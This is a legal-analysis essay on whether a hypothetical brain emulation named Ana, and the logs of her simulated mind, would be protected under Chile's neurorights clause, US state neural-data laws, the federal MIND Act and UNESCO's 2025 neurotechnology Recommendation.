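The constitutional clause seems to add protection in two situations. The first is when data are anonymous. The 1999 law doesn't cover data that nobody can connect to an identifiable person, which is why Emotiv stressed that its research data were anonymous. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues doubt that they were, since the company might only have replaced the names with codes. The constitutional clause protects information that comes from brain activity even if nobody can connect it to a person.

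This would matter less to Ana than to most people, at least for her raw state. Nobody can anonymise a complete copy of a mind, because anyone could run the copy and ask it who it is. But a distress score of 8 could be anybody's once her name is removed, and a company could sell millions of such scores as statistics.

The other situation is a later change in the law. No. 4 lets the legislature choose the form and conditions of personal data protection. No. 1 also leaves the details to the legislature, but instructs it to give special protection to brain activity and the information from it. If Congress passed a statute that gave brain recordings no more protection than ordinary purchase records, a court might strike it down under No. 1. This hasn't happened, so although the reply is right about the text, the critics are right that the clause has added little in practice so far.

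### The laws that would fill in the detail

The right to special protection is vague because the clause leaves ordinary legislation to decide who may read what, and when. The clause therefore doesn't forbid all inspection, but it also provides no rule a welfare agency could use to determine when inspection is allowed.

The bill meant to answer such questions, Boletín 13.828-19, has been in Congress since 2020. It has passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. According to Stanford Law School, a committee heard presentations on the bill that month and scheduled a session with experts including Yuste. Belisario and colleagues had thought the bill was unlikely to be revived. The hearings have revived it, but it still may not pass.

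The bill's treatment of people who can't consent is especially relevant to Ana. The bill would require strict, specific informed consent, and critics whom Belisario and colleagues discuss say this would ban brain–computer interfaces for patients who can't give it. Some of those patients might have no other way to communicate. The critics also worry about the bill's effect on emergency stroke care and on brain monitoring during anaesthesia and neurosurgery. Most of these criticisms date from 2021, and later amendments may have addressed some of them. But a rule against reading a brain without the person's current consent would also stop anyone from checking on Ana if she were too distressed to answer.

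Chile's new general data-protection law, Law 21.719, has also been delayed, from 1 December 2026 to 15 October 2027. Congress approved the law in 2024. Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026), a law firm's client bulletin, describes the government's bill of 1 September, which sought a one-year delay. El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the Senate shortened the delay and the Chamber gave its final approval on 17 November. Diario Financiero's *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso* confirms that the official gazette has published the postponement. The government had missed its June deadline for appointing the new data-protection agency's council, after the Senate rejected its nominees.

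Once the law applies, an organisation will have to assess the risks before any data processing that is likely to seriously endanger people's rights. The assessment is always compulsory for large-scale processing and for sensitive data handled under an exception to consent. A welfare agency that read Ana without her permission would probably fall into the second category, if the law covered her at all. But the organisation carries out the assessment itself. If a high risk remains, European rules require it to consult the regulator, while in Chile consultation is optional. The old law applies until October 2027. In La Tercera's *Postergación de la Ley 21.719*, the lawyer Felipe Harboe explains that the consumer agency will go on overseeing personal data in consumer dealings, and that anyone affected can still bring a constitutional action under No. 4.

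### Does Ana have brain activity?

Suppose Ana's servers are in Chile and her sister goes to court for her. Anyone may file a *recurso de protección* on behalf of the person affected, so her sister could do this even if the company had paused Ana. Ana's complaint would also be more concrete than Girardi's, since the company records her whole state every second. Leaving aside whether Ana counts as a person in law, the court would have to decide whether anything on the servers is "brain activity".

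On a literal reading of the clause, what happens on Ana's servers isn't brain activity, because only brains have brain activity and technicians cut up Ana's brain before her emulation first ran. The servers perform calculations about neurons, which are no more brain activity than a simulated storm is real wind. The best argument for this reading is the clause's history. Congress started with a proposal about the mind but settled on a text about the brain because it couldn't define the mind well enough. A judge who took "brain" to mean "whatever does a brain's job" would bring back the concept that Congress had dropped.

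The judge would also have to decide where the protection ends. A drug company might simulate a generic human cortex to test a sedative, and presumably nobody wants the constitution to protect that. The judge could exclude it on the grounds that the clause protects people and there is nobody in the simulated cortex, but courts would then have to determine which simulations have somebody in them, which is much harder than defining "thoughts".

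A purposive reading begins with the paragraph's opening words, which put technology at the service of people and require respect for their psychic integrity. On this reading, brain activity gets special protection because it produces a person's mind and can reveal it. In 2021 human minds existed only in brains, so the legislators had no reason to look for a wider word. The strongest argument for this reading is a comparison with Girardi, whose headset picked up faint voltages through his scalp that software used to estimate his mood. If those voltages deserve special protection because of what they might reveal about a mind, it would be very strange to deny that protection to Ana's log, which contains the state of every simulated neuron.

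Belisario and colleagues do not want to extend neurorights, but they may offer Ana a better argument than the clause does. They object that neurorights treat the brain as the person, when emotions and freedom belong to the whole human being. They would rather have courts interpret existing rights dynamically, without tying them to any particular technology. The terms "psychic integrity" and "private life" do not refer to anatomy, so a court that took this advice could protect Ana without deciding whether she has a brain.

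A Chilean court hearing the case today would probably read "brain activity" literally, because the purposive reading would require it to settle a scientific and philosophical dispute to broaden a fairly specific phrase. The older rights are a more promising route, but the Supreme Court based its reasoning in Girardi's case on the dignity of the human person, and the company would certainly deny that Ana is a human person.

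### Information from a brain that no longer exists

Ana's lawyer could concede that she has no brain activity and argue that her logs are information from her original's.

The wording is awkward for this argument because it protects only information that comes from brain activity. Any recordings researchers made while the original was alive clearly qualify. The connectome is more doubtful because it comes from images of dead, inactive tissue. The lawyer could reply that experience shaped the neural connections, so the tissue holds information about past activity. It would also be perverse to protect an afternoon's EEG but not the wiring that stores a lifetime of memories. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues similarly suggest that structural brain data deserve stronger protection than data on passing responses, because structural data reveal more permanent characteristics.

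If the court accepts this, nearly everything in Ana's state on her first morning comes from her original's brain activity. Whether that is still true after years of running depends on what "coming from" means. The computer calculates each state from the previous one and from what Ana sees and hears, so every later state can be traced back causally to the original's brain activity. On a purely causal test, a log made thirty years later would still qualify, but so would every letter the original ever wrote, since her brain activity caused those too. A test this broad can't explain why the constitution singled out brain information.

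A narrower test would protect a log only to the extent that it reveals the original's brain activity. It would easily cover a log of Ana remembering her eighth birthday, but mostly exclude one of last night's quarrel with her sister, although that log may show that she still has her original's temper. Ana's protection would shrink as she lived, and her newest thoughts, which are probably the most useful to the company, would be the least protected. Teo, whose host scanned him as a newborn, would have had almost no protection from the start.

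It is also unclear whose right it would be. Girardi sued over information from his own brain. If the law regards Ana and her original as two people, Ana would be relying on a dead woman's right. The woman's heirs might claim that right instead, and they might even want the logs opened.

The "derived information" argument therefore works best for the scan file and Ana's earliest logs. It offers little protection for her current thoughts unless the court first accepts that her simulated activity is brain activity. If it did, her distress scores and decoded thoughts would be information derived from her own activity, no matter how long she had been running.

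## Whether simulated brain states are neural data under US state laws

In Chile, Ana's case would depend on the words "brain activity", which no Chilean statute has defined. Several US states have defined something close to it. Colorado and California passed the first laws on neural data in 2024, Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. Most of these states added neural data to the list of sensitive information in an existing privacy law, so that the existing duties for such information would also apply to brain recordings.

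These laws protect a "consumer" or an "individual", and whether an emulation can be either is a separate question. Even if Ana qualified and lived in all six places at once, her lawyer would still have to show that the company's logs contain neural data.

### The definitions

*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four state definitions of neural data. All four refer to measuring the activity of someone's nervous system, but they differ in what else they include and what they exclude. Vermont's definition, which the law firm Cooley quotes in *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), matches Connecticut's word for word.

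| Law, and when it takes effect | Core of the definition | Nervous system | Device | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Information from "the measurement of the activity" of the nervous system | Central or peripheral | A device must be able to process it, or help to | Only if someone uses it, or means to use it, for identification |
| California, January 2025 | Information "generated by measuring the activity" of the nervous system | Central or peripheral | Not mentioned | Not if "inferred from nonneural information" |
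| Montana, October 2025 | Information that neurotechnologies capture, that comes from measuring activity, or that is "associated with neural activity" | Central or peripheral | One of three alternatives | Not "downstream physical effects", such as breathing rate |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | "Any information" from measuring the activity of the nervous system | Central only | Not mentioned | None stated |
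| Vermont, January 2028 | Same as Connecticut | Central only | Not mentioned | None stated |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. A headband that records brainwaves therefore falls within Connecticut's definition, while a wristband that picks up nerve signals in the forearm probably doesn't. Including the peripheral nerves makes a definition too broad, because nerves take part in nearly everything a body does. Victory points out that the movement of a computer mouse could technically count as neural data.

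California and Montana narrowed their definitions to avoid such results. In California, a guess about someone's mood based on her browsing history isn't neural data, because it is inferred from non-neural information. Montana excludes the bodily effects of nerve activity, giving pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate as examples.

Colorado's definition of neural data is narrower than it looks because the state protects such data only as a kind of "biological data", which must be used, or intended for use, to identify someone. Victory doubts that this covers much, since companies don't usually identify people by their brain signals. It might cover more in Ana's case. If the company copied her, both emulations would answer to her name and know her passwords, so comparing their stored states might be the surest way to tell them apart. The logs would meet Colorado's condition if the host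 used them for this, but not if it used them only to check for distress.

Delaware's position is less clear. The legislature's page for *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill, HB 380, on 2 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* lists neural data among the new kinds of sensitive data but doesn't define it. The bill's official synopsis describes an effort to bring Delaware closer to other states, so it is reasonable to guess, but not certain, that Delaware uses Connecticut's wording.

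Delaware's law differs from the earlier laws in how it handles inferences. The official press release, Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, explains that an inference drawn from other data becomes sensitive when someone uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Yuste's campaign group, the Neurorights Foundation, had advised against this approach. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* tells legislatures to leave out what companies infer from non-neural sensors, because the first four states all considered including it and decided not to. The Foundation attributes those decisions to opposition from both parties and from the companies that collect such data, and adds that the data are much less sensitive. Victory disagrees with the last point, arguing that heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech together may reveal more about someone's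 emotions than a direct recording of her nerves.

On 18 May, Vermont's governor signed a second act, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which recognises each individual's right to "mental and neural data privacy". It defines none of its terms and imposes no duties on companies because, as Cooley explains, the legislature removed all the enforceable provisions before passing it. The wording still sounds much more promising for Ana, since mental privacy needn't involve a nervous system. An advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027, and could in principle propose one that covers emulations.

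### What Congress has done

Congress has not passed a neural-data law. The main proposal, the MIND Act (*Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*), would chiefly order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject and report within a year. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced it on 29 September 2025. In June 2026, PolicySoup's legislative tracker page, *MIND Act of 2025*, still listed the bill as in committee.

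The bill defines neural data in the usual way, as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system. A second category covers signals such as voice, sleep and heart-rate variability that can reveal a mental state indirectly. Unusually, the bill would also have the Commission recommend standards for "computational models of the brain" and consider separate consent for using people's neural data to build or run them. This provision comes closer to Ana's situation than anything else in these texts, but it concerns a model that somebody makes from a person's data, whereas Ana claims to be a person with data of her own.

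EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that the SECURE Data Act, a federal proposal, would stop states from strengthening their privacy laws as technology changes. If EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, is right, a state legislature might be unable to add emulations to its definition of neural data later.

### Reading a variable and measuring a nerve

A program finds the firing rate of a single neuron in Ana's model by counting its spikes, the moments when it fires, over some period. Forty spikes in half a second make a rate of 80 per second. Ana's lawyer has to persuade a court that the program measured the activity of her nervous system by counting these spikes.

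Someone arguing that simulated brain states are neural data could start by pointing out that the core definitions don't mention electrodes. Cooley describes Vermont's as technology-neutral. An engineer who reads a counter to see how busy a processor is would say that she is measuring its load. Girardi's headset also depended on this sort of reading, because the software that estimated his stress worked on numbers.

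The company would probably focus its reply on the word "generated". A brainwave recording doesn't exist until someone takes the measurement, but the computer has to calculate Ana's voltages to run her, so they exist whether or not anybody looks at them. On this view, the model generates the information and the inspector only copies it without measuring anything, just as a forecaster can look up tomorrow's temperature in her weather model without measuring it.

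That works fairly well for voltages but less well for firing rates. A simple model like Shiu's doesn't need to store a firing rate. Someone has to pick a neuron and a period and count the spikes, which produces new information. The weather comparison also has a problem, because the forecaster's number is a prediction about air somewhere else and may be wrong, whereas Ana's spikes are part of her own thinking, if she thinks at all, and not a prediction about another brain.

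Her lawyer could therefore argue that "measuring" and "activity" apply without stretching either word very far. "Nervous system" is much harder, because in ordinary and medical usage it means living tissue. The Neurorights Foundation recommends a definition that the American Medical Association adopted in 2025 and calls the "consensus medical definition", and doctors don't use it to mean software. Montana's text is the least helpful to her because it defines neural activity as the activity of "neurons or glial cells" (glia are the cells that support neurons), and the variables in an emulation aren't cells.

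However, at least in Vermont, a court could include Ana without contradicting any statutory definition. The Vermont General Assembly's *House Proposal of Amendment* defines fifty terms, but not "nervous system" or "central nervous system". A judge could decide that an individual's nervous system is whatever carries the signals by which she perceives, thinks and acts, which in Ana's case is the running model. Excluding her would be as odd as it was in Chile, since the judge would protect data from a meditation headband but not the thoughts of someone already accepted as an individual.

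A simulated cortex used for testing sedatives is less of a problem under the US laws than under the Chilean clause. The US laws protect the nervous system of "an individual" or "a consumer", and a generic cortex is not any particular person's, so most laboratory simulations are not covered.

A court today would probably still rule against her. Legislators refused to extend their definitions even to heart-rate monitors on living people, so it's hard to argue that they meant to include servers without saying so. Her lawyer could answer that they left out heart-rate monitors partly because they thought the data less sensitive, which nobody could say of a complete record of a mind. That is a good reason to amend the laws, but it would be a stretch for a judge to read "nervous system" as including a server, particularly when a company may face penalties for breaking a rule it couldn't have found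 in the text.

Different drafting could remove some of the dispute. Cooley (2026), a survey of bills introduced in early 2026, describes an Illinois proposal, HB 5179, that covers information a neural device can monitor or record. The text on the Illinois General Assembly website defines neural data as information that "concerns the activity" of a nervous system, so nobody would have to decide whether reading a variable counts as measuring. The bill would still leave open whether an emulation has a "nervous system". Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five enacted laws in July 2026, and HB 5179 was not among them.

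### The scan

The scan of the original came from a real brain, so the company can't object that the nervous system was only simulated. But the scan consists of images of fixed, dead tissue, and the definitions are mostly about activity.

As under the Chilean clause, recordings of the living brain are clearly covered, though Colorado's condition about identification still applies. Images of the brain's wiring are not neural data. A lawyer might argue that they should count because an expert can use the wiring to predict activity, as Shiu's fly model did for feeding and grooming, but the images still don't measure that activity.

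Colorado's wider category of biological data covers structure as well as activity, because the data can come from analysing someone's "neural properties, compositions, or activities". The identification condition still applies, and a company that used the scan only to build Ana would have a good argument that it wasn't identifying anyone. Montana's phrase "associated with neural activity" might also cover the connectome, since past activity helped to shape it. The company would argue that the phrase means data about activity, and a court could easily agree.

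Montana's legislature added neural data to a statute on genetic privacy. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) lists a right under that statute to have one's biological samples destroyed. If brain sections count as samples, the person whose brain was sectioned might have had a clearer right over the tissue than over the images made from it.

### Five kinds of information about Ana

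The table below applies each definition to the scan and to four things the company could read from the emulation. "Broad reading only" means the information is neural data only if a simulated nervous system counts as a nervous system. Delaware is missing because its definition is uncertain.

| Information | California | Colorado | Montana | Connecticut and Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the original's brain | No | Not neural data, but biological data if used for identification | Doubtful | No |
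| Simulated firing rates | Broad reading only | Broad reading only, and only if used for identification | Broad reading only | Broad reading only |
| Distress score computed from firing rates | Broad reading only | Broad reading only, and only if used for identification | Broad reading only | Broad reading only |
| Decoded inner speech | Broad reading only | Broad reading only, and only if used for identification | Broad reading only | Broad reading only |
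| Simulated heart rate | Probably not | Probably not neural data, but perhaps biological data if used for identification | No | No |

The distress score and the inner speech have the same legal status as the firing rates, because the company derives them from the firing rates. This is clearest in California, where the definition excludes information inferred from non-neural information. If her firing rates are neural, the exclusion doesn't apply to a score computed from them. If they aren't, the score falls outside the core definition and within the exclusion.

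Suppose Ana silently rehearses what she wants to say to her sister, and then says it aloud in her simulated living room. On the broad reading, the decoded rehearsal is neural data. A recording of the spoken words is not, because it captures the movements of a simulated mouth, and Montana excludes movement. There is some reason for this distinction, since people usually have some choice about what they say aloud.

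*Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) places heart rate outside the first four laws. Ana has no heart, though her model may include a simulated body. Her lawyer can't avoid Montana's exclusion by arguing that a simulated pulse isn't a physical effect, because Ana needs the court to accept that simulated neurons are neurons. Her argument is slightly stronger in California and Colorado if the program calculates the pulse from simulated peripheral nerves, but the result is still information about a heart.

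The distress score may count as sensitive data even if it isn't neural data. Vermont's House text also treats as sensitive any data that reveal a mental health condition, and any personal data that a company uses to identify a consumer's mental health status. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026), Delaware's new law covers mental health status and inferences about it. None of this wording refers to nerves or brains. If Ana is an individual and can suffer, a distress score of 8 out of 10 is plausibly information about her mental health, whatever she runs on.

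This argument is much better than the one about nervous systems, but it protects her thoughts unevenly. Vermont's list also includes religious beliefs and sex life, so a decoded prayer would qualify. But the quarrel with her sister might reveal nothing on the list, in which case the company could treat it as ordinary personal data.

### What protection would mean

If Ana wins and her logs are neural data, California would give her the least protection. Under the rules that Spivack and Victory set out, the company could keep using the logs until she told it to limit that use, and the extra protection applies only when a business uses neural data to infer something about her. Computing a distress score surely counts as such an inference. But she couldn't stop any use necessary for the service an average customer would reasonably expect, and a host could argue that its customers expect it to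 notice when they are in pain.

Vermont is stricter, because a company needs consent and must also show that the processing is reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected the data for. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent, so Girardi's clicks on Emotiv's terms might not have been enough there. Selling Ana's logs to advertisers would require consent separate from her consent to a distress monitor. Cooley thinks a company could credibly claim that training its own AI on customers' neural data is necessary to improve the product they signed up for. Ana's host could make the same claim about using her logs to train a better distress monitor.

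Delaware also requires both consent and necessity, and Connecticut probably does too. Spivack and Victory summarise Connecticut's rule as though necessity could replace consent, but Mathews describes it as an opt-in law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* reports that Vermont's law closely resembles Connecticut's. The difference would matter for Ana because a host that could rely on necessity alone might read her in an emergency without asking.

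Montana requires separate express consent for collecting neural data, for passing them to a named third party, for research, and for marketing or sale. A company would need Ana's consent before sending anything to a university, and further consent before storing her outside the United States.

Some of these rights would have surprising effects if a court applied them literally to an emulation. Vermont's House text defines processing to include storing, using and modifying data, and running Ana involves all three continuously. If her raw state is neural data, the company needs her consent to run her as well as to inspect her. Colorado's rules, as Spivack and Victory describe them, require a company to delete sensitive data, or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible, within a reasonable time after someone withdraws consent. A headset customer would lose only some recordings, but if Ana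 withdrew consent because she disliked the monitoring, the company would have to erase her or make her permanently inaccessible.

A sensible court would order the deletion of only the logs that other people read, not the copy that runs her. None of the definitions distinguishes the two, because headset users have never needed the distinction. The company could argue that deleting her running copy along with the logs would be absurd, so legislators can't have meant these laws to cover simulated minds.

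Colorado also requires a company to renew a person's consent if they haven't interacted with it for 24 months. If the company paused Ana for two years, it would have to start running her again to ask whether it could keep her logs.

The right to a portable copy of one's data, which Vermont grants where technically feasible, might be the most valuable of all. Since a complete record of Ana is also a copy of her, she could take it to another host and then ask the first company to delete the data it held. Consumer law has never had to address whether she would then have moved or been replaced.

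### Who has to comply

The company might be too small for some of these laws to apply. Vermont's main rules cover businesses that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers in a year, so a host with a few hundred emulations would not be covered by them, though it would still be subject to the separate rules on health data. Delaware's basic threshold is 10,000 consumers. Connecticut's law applies to any business that handles sensitive data, regardless of the number of consumers.

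Experts disagree about who must comply with the Colorado and Montana laws. In Colorado, Mathews finds no minimum number of people whose neural data a company must handle before the law applies, while Spivack and Victory list the ordinary threshold of 100,000 people, or 25,000 if the company profits from selling their data. In Montana, Mathews thinks the law covers anyone who handles residents' neural data. Victory notes that the legislature kept the old definition of "entity", which covers only organisations that sell genetic tests or use genetic data. On his reading, the law would bind a host that analysed the original person's genes to help model her cells, but not one that worked from images alone.

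Ana would also have trouble enforcing her rights. In Vermont only the attorney general can act, and in California individuals can sue only over data breaches. If the company ignored her, she would have to convince an official to take up her case.

None of these laws does much to restrain the welfare agency. Vermont exempts public bodies in the ordinary course of their work, Delaware and Montana also have exemptions for them, and California's law applies to for-profit businesses. This is mostly because these laws were written as consumer laws, to deal with companies that profit from their customers' data, while US lawyers usually look to constitutional law for limits on government.

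The company must still follow the rules when it hands over the logs, so the agency can't get everything by asking. But Vermont's law has exceptions for complying with other laws, investigations and subpoenas. If the legislature ordered hosts to report distress, the company could comply without Ana's consent. The House text also exempts information kept solely to notify an individual's chosen contacts in an emergency. Ana could use this exemption to have the company alert her sister if Ana's distress passed a set level, without opening her logs to the agency.

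Some proposals would bind the authorities directly. The MIND Act would require federal agencies, but not a state welfare agency, to follow guidance on which uses of neurotechnology are allowed. Cooley's survey also describes a California bill, AB 1883, that would ban private and public employers from using workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data. The bill would help Ana only if she had a job and her logs were neural data.

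Montana already goes further. According to Mathews, its authorities need a search warrant, or a subpoena based on probable cause, to obtain a person's neural data, unless she has waived her privacy rights. Probable cause usually means good grounds to suspect a crime. The agency might have such grounds if it suspected the company of torturing Ana, assuming that torturing an emulation is a crime. If she were merely miserable, the agency would have no such grounds and would need her permission to learn this from her neural data.

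## UNESCO's Recommendation and other non-binding international standards

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than the US neural-data laws because it addresses how governments use neurotechnology, as well as companies, and covers some data that don't come from nerves. But it is not legally binding, so Ana couldn't sue anyone merely for ignoring it.

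### From first draft to adoption

UNESCO's General Conference, in which all its member countries vote, ordered the drafting of the Recommendation in November 2023. *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026), written by the acting director of the agency's ethics division, gives the timetable. A group of 24 experts first met in April 2024, consulted the public over the summer and finished a first draft in August. UNESCO sent it to governments on 23 September and asked for comments by the end of the year. In May 2025, 160 experts from 80 countries spent five days negotiating the text.

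The Recommendation's wording changed between drafts, so it matters which version a quotation comes from. Governments commented on UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024). *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), a post on the technology blog The Sociable, quotes the next version at length. The post appeared five days after the May negotiations ended and doesn't make clear whether its quotations come from before or after them. In January 2026, UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions published a booklet on the adopted text. It gives paragraph numbers but mostly paraphrases, so the Recommendation's own wording may differ slightly.

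Sources disagree about the adoption date. In October, UNESCO (2025) told journalists to expect a vote on 12 or 13 November. UN News (2025) then reported that members had formally adopted the text on 5 November, and UNESCO's press release *Ethics of neurotechnology* also described it as "adopted today". *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, gives 12 November.

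The best-supported adoption date is 11 November. The national commissions give this date, as does the formal citation in *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a scientific review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity. A committee of the General Conference usually considers such texts before the full meeting votes, which probably explains the reports of 5 November. The Recommendation entered into force on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK commission.

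### What governments have to do about it

Unlike a UNESCO convention, which binds the countries that ratify it, a recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to follow its contents. UNESCO's constitution does require each member to put a new recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it, and to report on what it has done. A government can meet both duties and still reject the entire recommendation.

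Soft law has influence mainly when lawmakers, regulators and others draw on it. Inside Privacy suggests that the Recommendation could become a starting point for binding legislation, or that regulators could cite it as persuasive authority when they enforce existing privacy laws. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, which it considers partly inspired by UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI. The timing weakens this example, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted that recommendation. Any influence must have come from UNESCO's drafts or during the later negotiations over the Act.

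The Recommendation could influence Vermont law more directly, because the advisory council that has to define the state's new privacy right could copy UNESCO's definitions. A court might also consult the Recommendation if a statute has two plausible readings. However, a text from 2025 is poor evidence of what legislators meant by words they enacted earlier, so it would do little to change how a Chilean judge understands "brain activity" in a clause from 2021.

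### What the text covers

The table compares the three versions. "Not reported" means that the booklet and Inside Privacy's summary don't mention the point.

| Subject | First draft, September 2024 | Draft quoted in May 2025 | Adopted text, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural data | Data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system | The same | The same |
| Other data | "Cognitive biometric data", which include eye movements or typing rhythm when someone uses them to infer mental states | "Non-neural data allowing cognitive states inferences" | Indirect neural data and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states |
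| Consent | Free and informed, by opting in | "Prior, free and informed", by opting in | Explicit opt-in or a legal basis |
| People without capacity | A surrogate may consent, considering their best interests | A legal representative or guardian authorises the use, pursuing their best interests | Not reported |
| Surveillance of mental states | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if "arbitrary and/or unlawful" |
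| Interrogation without consent | Ruled out in law enforcement and in criminal and civil justice | Ruled out in law enforcement | Not reported |
| Life-threatening emergencies | No exception in the consent rule | Not reported | An exception for medical emergencies |

Unlike most of the US definitions, all three versions of UNESCO's definition of neural data include structural data, so the scan of the person Ana was copied from qualifies without further argument.

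According to Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), paragraphs 85 and 86 of the adopted text call on governments to consider treating neural data, and other data that allow inferences about mental states, as sensitive personal data. They also call on governments to address companies that require people to hand over these data in exchange for goods or services. Ana's host could demand an extreme version of this exchange by offering to run her only if she accepted full logging. Unlike a customer who can decline to buy a headset, Ana would stop running if she refused.

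Paragraph 90 of the 2024 draft would have been more useful to her, but it may have been dropped. It said nobody could hold proprietary rights over neural data, so if she counted as having a nervous system, the company couldn't have claimed to own her logs as neural data. The draft had a whole chapter on intellectual property, but Feinholz's list of the later version's policy chapters doesn't include one. In the 2025 passages that The Sociable quotes, UNESCO only asks governments to consider managing intellectual property in ways that promote open science.

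### Consent, guardians and emergencies

Paragraph 49 of the 2024 draft of the Recommendation required free and informed consent for collecting, processing, modifying or sharing neural data. According to the UNESCO booklet, the adopted text is looser because it lets governments require either an explicit opt-in or a legal basis, and neither is necessary in a life-threatening medical emergency.

The emergency exception would presumably let doctors monitor an unconscious patient's brain without waiting for permission. It fits Ana badly because distress can be terrible without being life-threatening, and a company with an intact backup could argue that no fault in her software threatens her life. If the company caught the problem too late, it could restore her from an earlier copy, though that might not count as Ana surviving.

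The Recommendation also allows access that has a legal basis, which is much broader than the emergency clause. A legislature could pass a law letting the welfare agency read Ana's distress scores without asking her, and the agency wouldn't have to show that her life was in danger. Someone who read only the emergency clause might therefore think the Recommendation protects her from welfare inspections far more strictly than it does.

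If Ana were too distressed to decide for herself, the 2025 draft would have the inspector seek authorisation from her legal representative or guardian. The guardian would have to pursue Ana's best interests, whereas the 2024 draft only required decision-makers to consider them. Neither draft explains what to do if someone has no guardian, which could easily happen to a newly started emulation. Both drafts include a right to refuse or withdraw at any time. The 2025 draft stresses this right where there is an imbalance of power, and there is a large one between Ana and the people who can pause her.

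The provisions on interrogation would matter if the agency wanted Ana's memories as evidence, perhaps to prosecute the company for mistreating her, but they wouldn't stop it from checking how she feels. Neither draft limits the rule to suspects, so the police couldn't get around it by calling Ana a witness. The 2025 draft no longer mentions civil justice in this rule, though it requires any use of neurotechnology in the justice system to respect human rights and protects people from having to testify against themselves. That last protection would do little for Ana if the company wanted to read her memories in a contract dispute with her sister.

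### When governments may watch a mind

Both drafts ruled out using neurotechnology for "surveillance of mental states", without qualification. In the UNESCO booklet's account of the adopted paragraph 75, governments should prevent only "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". Inside Privacy doesn't mention this qualifier, but its summary covers the whole passage in a few words about social control and surveillance. The booklet is better evidence because it is more specific and cites the paragraph.

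The qualifier closely resembles Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Surveillance is unacceptable if it is either unlawful or arbitrary. It is unlawful if no law permits it, but even lawful surveillance can be arbitrary, for example because it is unreasonable or goes much further than its purpose requires.

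So the adopted wording permits surveillance of mental states if it has a legal basis and isn't arbitrary. A statute would probably pass both tests if it let the welfare agency request Ana's distress score when the agency had good reason to think she was suffering. A statute that let the agency continuously decode every emulation's thoughts, in case one was unhappy, would probably be arbitrary even if parliament had approved it unanimously.

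The change helps the police as well as welfare inspectors. Police might be able to monitor a suspect's intentions under a court order, if a statute allowed it and there was strong evidence of a serious crime. The unqualified drafts would have prohibited this. A government that wants to abuse the technology can also pass its own statute, and then only the ban on arbitrary surveillance would restrict it.

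The qualifier seems to help governments that want to monitor people more than it helps doctors. One defence of it is that the drafts, read literally, might have stopped a hospital from continuously checking whether a patient under anaesthetic was in pain. But few people would call that surveillance, and both drafts encouraged medical uses elsewhere.

It also brings the Recommendation closer to Ienca and Andorno's position than to Wolpe's. Freedom of thought might still set an absolute limit, but only if a government that merely observes a thought counts as interfering with it.

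### The "humans only" clause

The Recommendation almost certainly doesn't cover non-biological minds. Paragraph 3 of UNESCO's 2024 draft states that it "focuses on humans only", while acknowledging that some considerations apply to animals in research. Paragraph 11 defines the nervous system anatomically, as the brain, the spinal cord and the peripheral nerves, including those of the gut, and describes its activity as the basis of mental states. A simulated brain falls outside this anatomical definition, even if it has memories and moods.

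The published accounts of the adopted text don't mention the "humans only" clause, so they don't show whether members kept or removed it. But the UNESCO booklet describes neurotechnologies as interacting with "the human nervous system" and bases the Recommendation on international human rights law. If members had extended the text to animals or machines, a summary would surely have mentioned it.

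The clause may be less damaging to Ana than it first appears, because it contrasts humans with laboratory animals and nothing suggests that the drafters were thinking about emulations. Ana could argue that she is a human who runs on a computer, so a text about humans includes her. The law of personhood would determine whether she can be human in this sense. The clause would exclude an emulated mouse either way.

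The 2024 draft's definition of neurotechnology could make Ana herself a regulated product. It covers software as well as hardware, and includes systems that "analyze, predict or modulate the nervous system". The company built Ana by analysing a nervous system, and her program reproduces what that system would have done. Her original's brain no longer exists, so the program has nothing left to predict, but the definition still fits Ana about as well as the definition of neural data fits her logs. The draft also recommends that governments consider a neurotechnology's whole life cycle, which for Ana would include her own "termination, disposal and recycling" if she fell under the definition.

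### Does protecting non-neural data protect minds?

Ana's lawyer would do better to start with paragraph 17 of the adopted text. According to Horiuchi, it calls for applying the same ethical principles to neural data, indirect neural data and non-neural data if they allow inferences about mental states. Skin conductance and eye movements aren't neural data, but they can reveal that someone is anxious. The national commissions explain that the Recommendation covers such information because it raises similar ethical and human rights issues.

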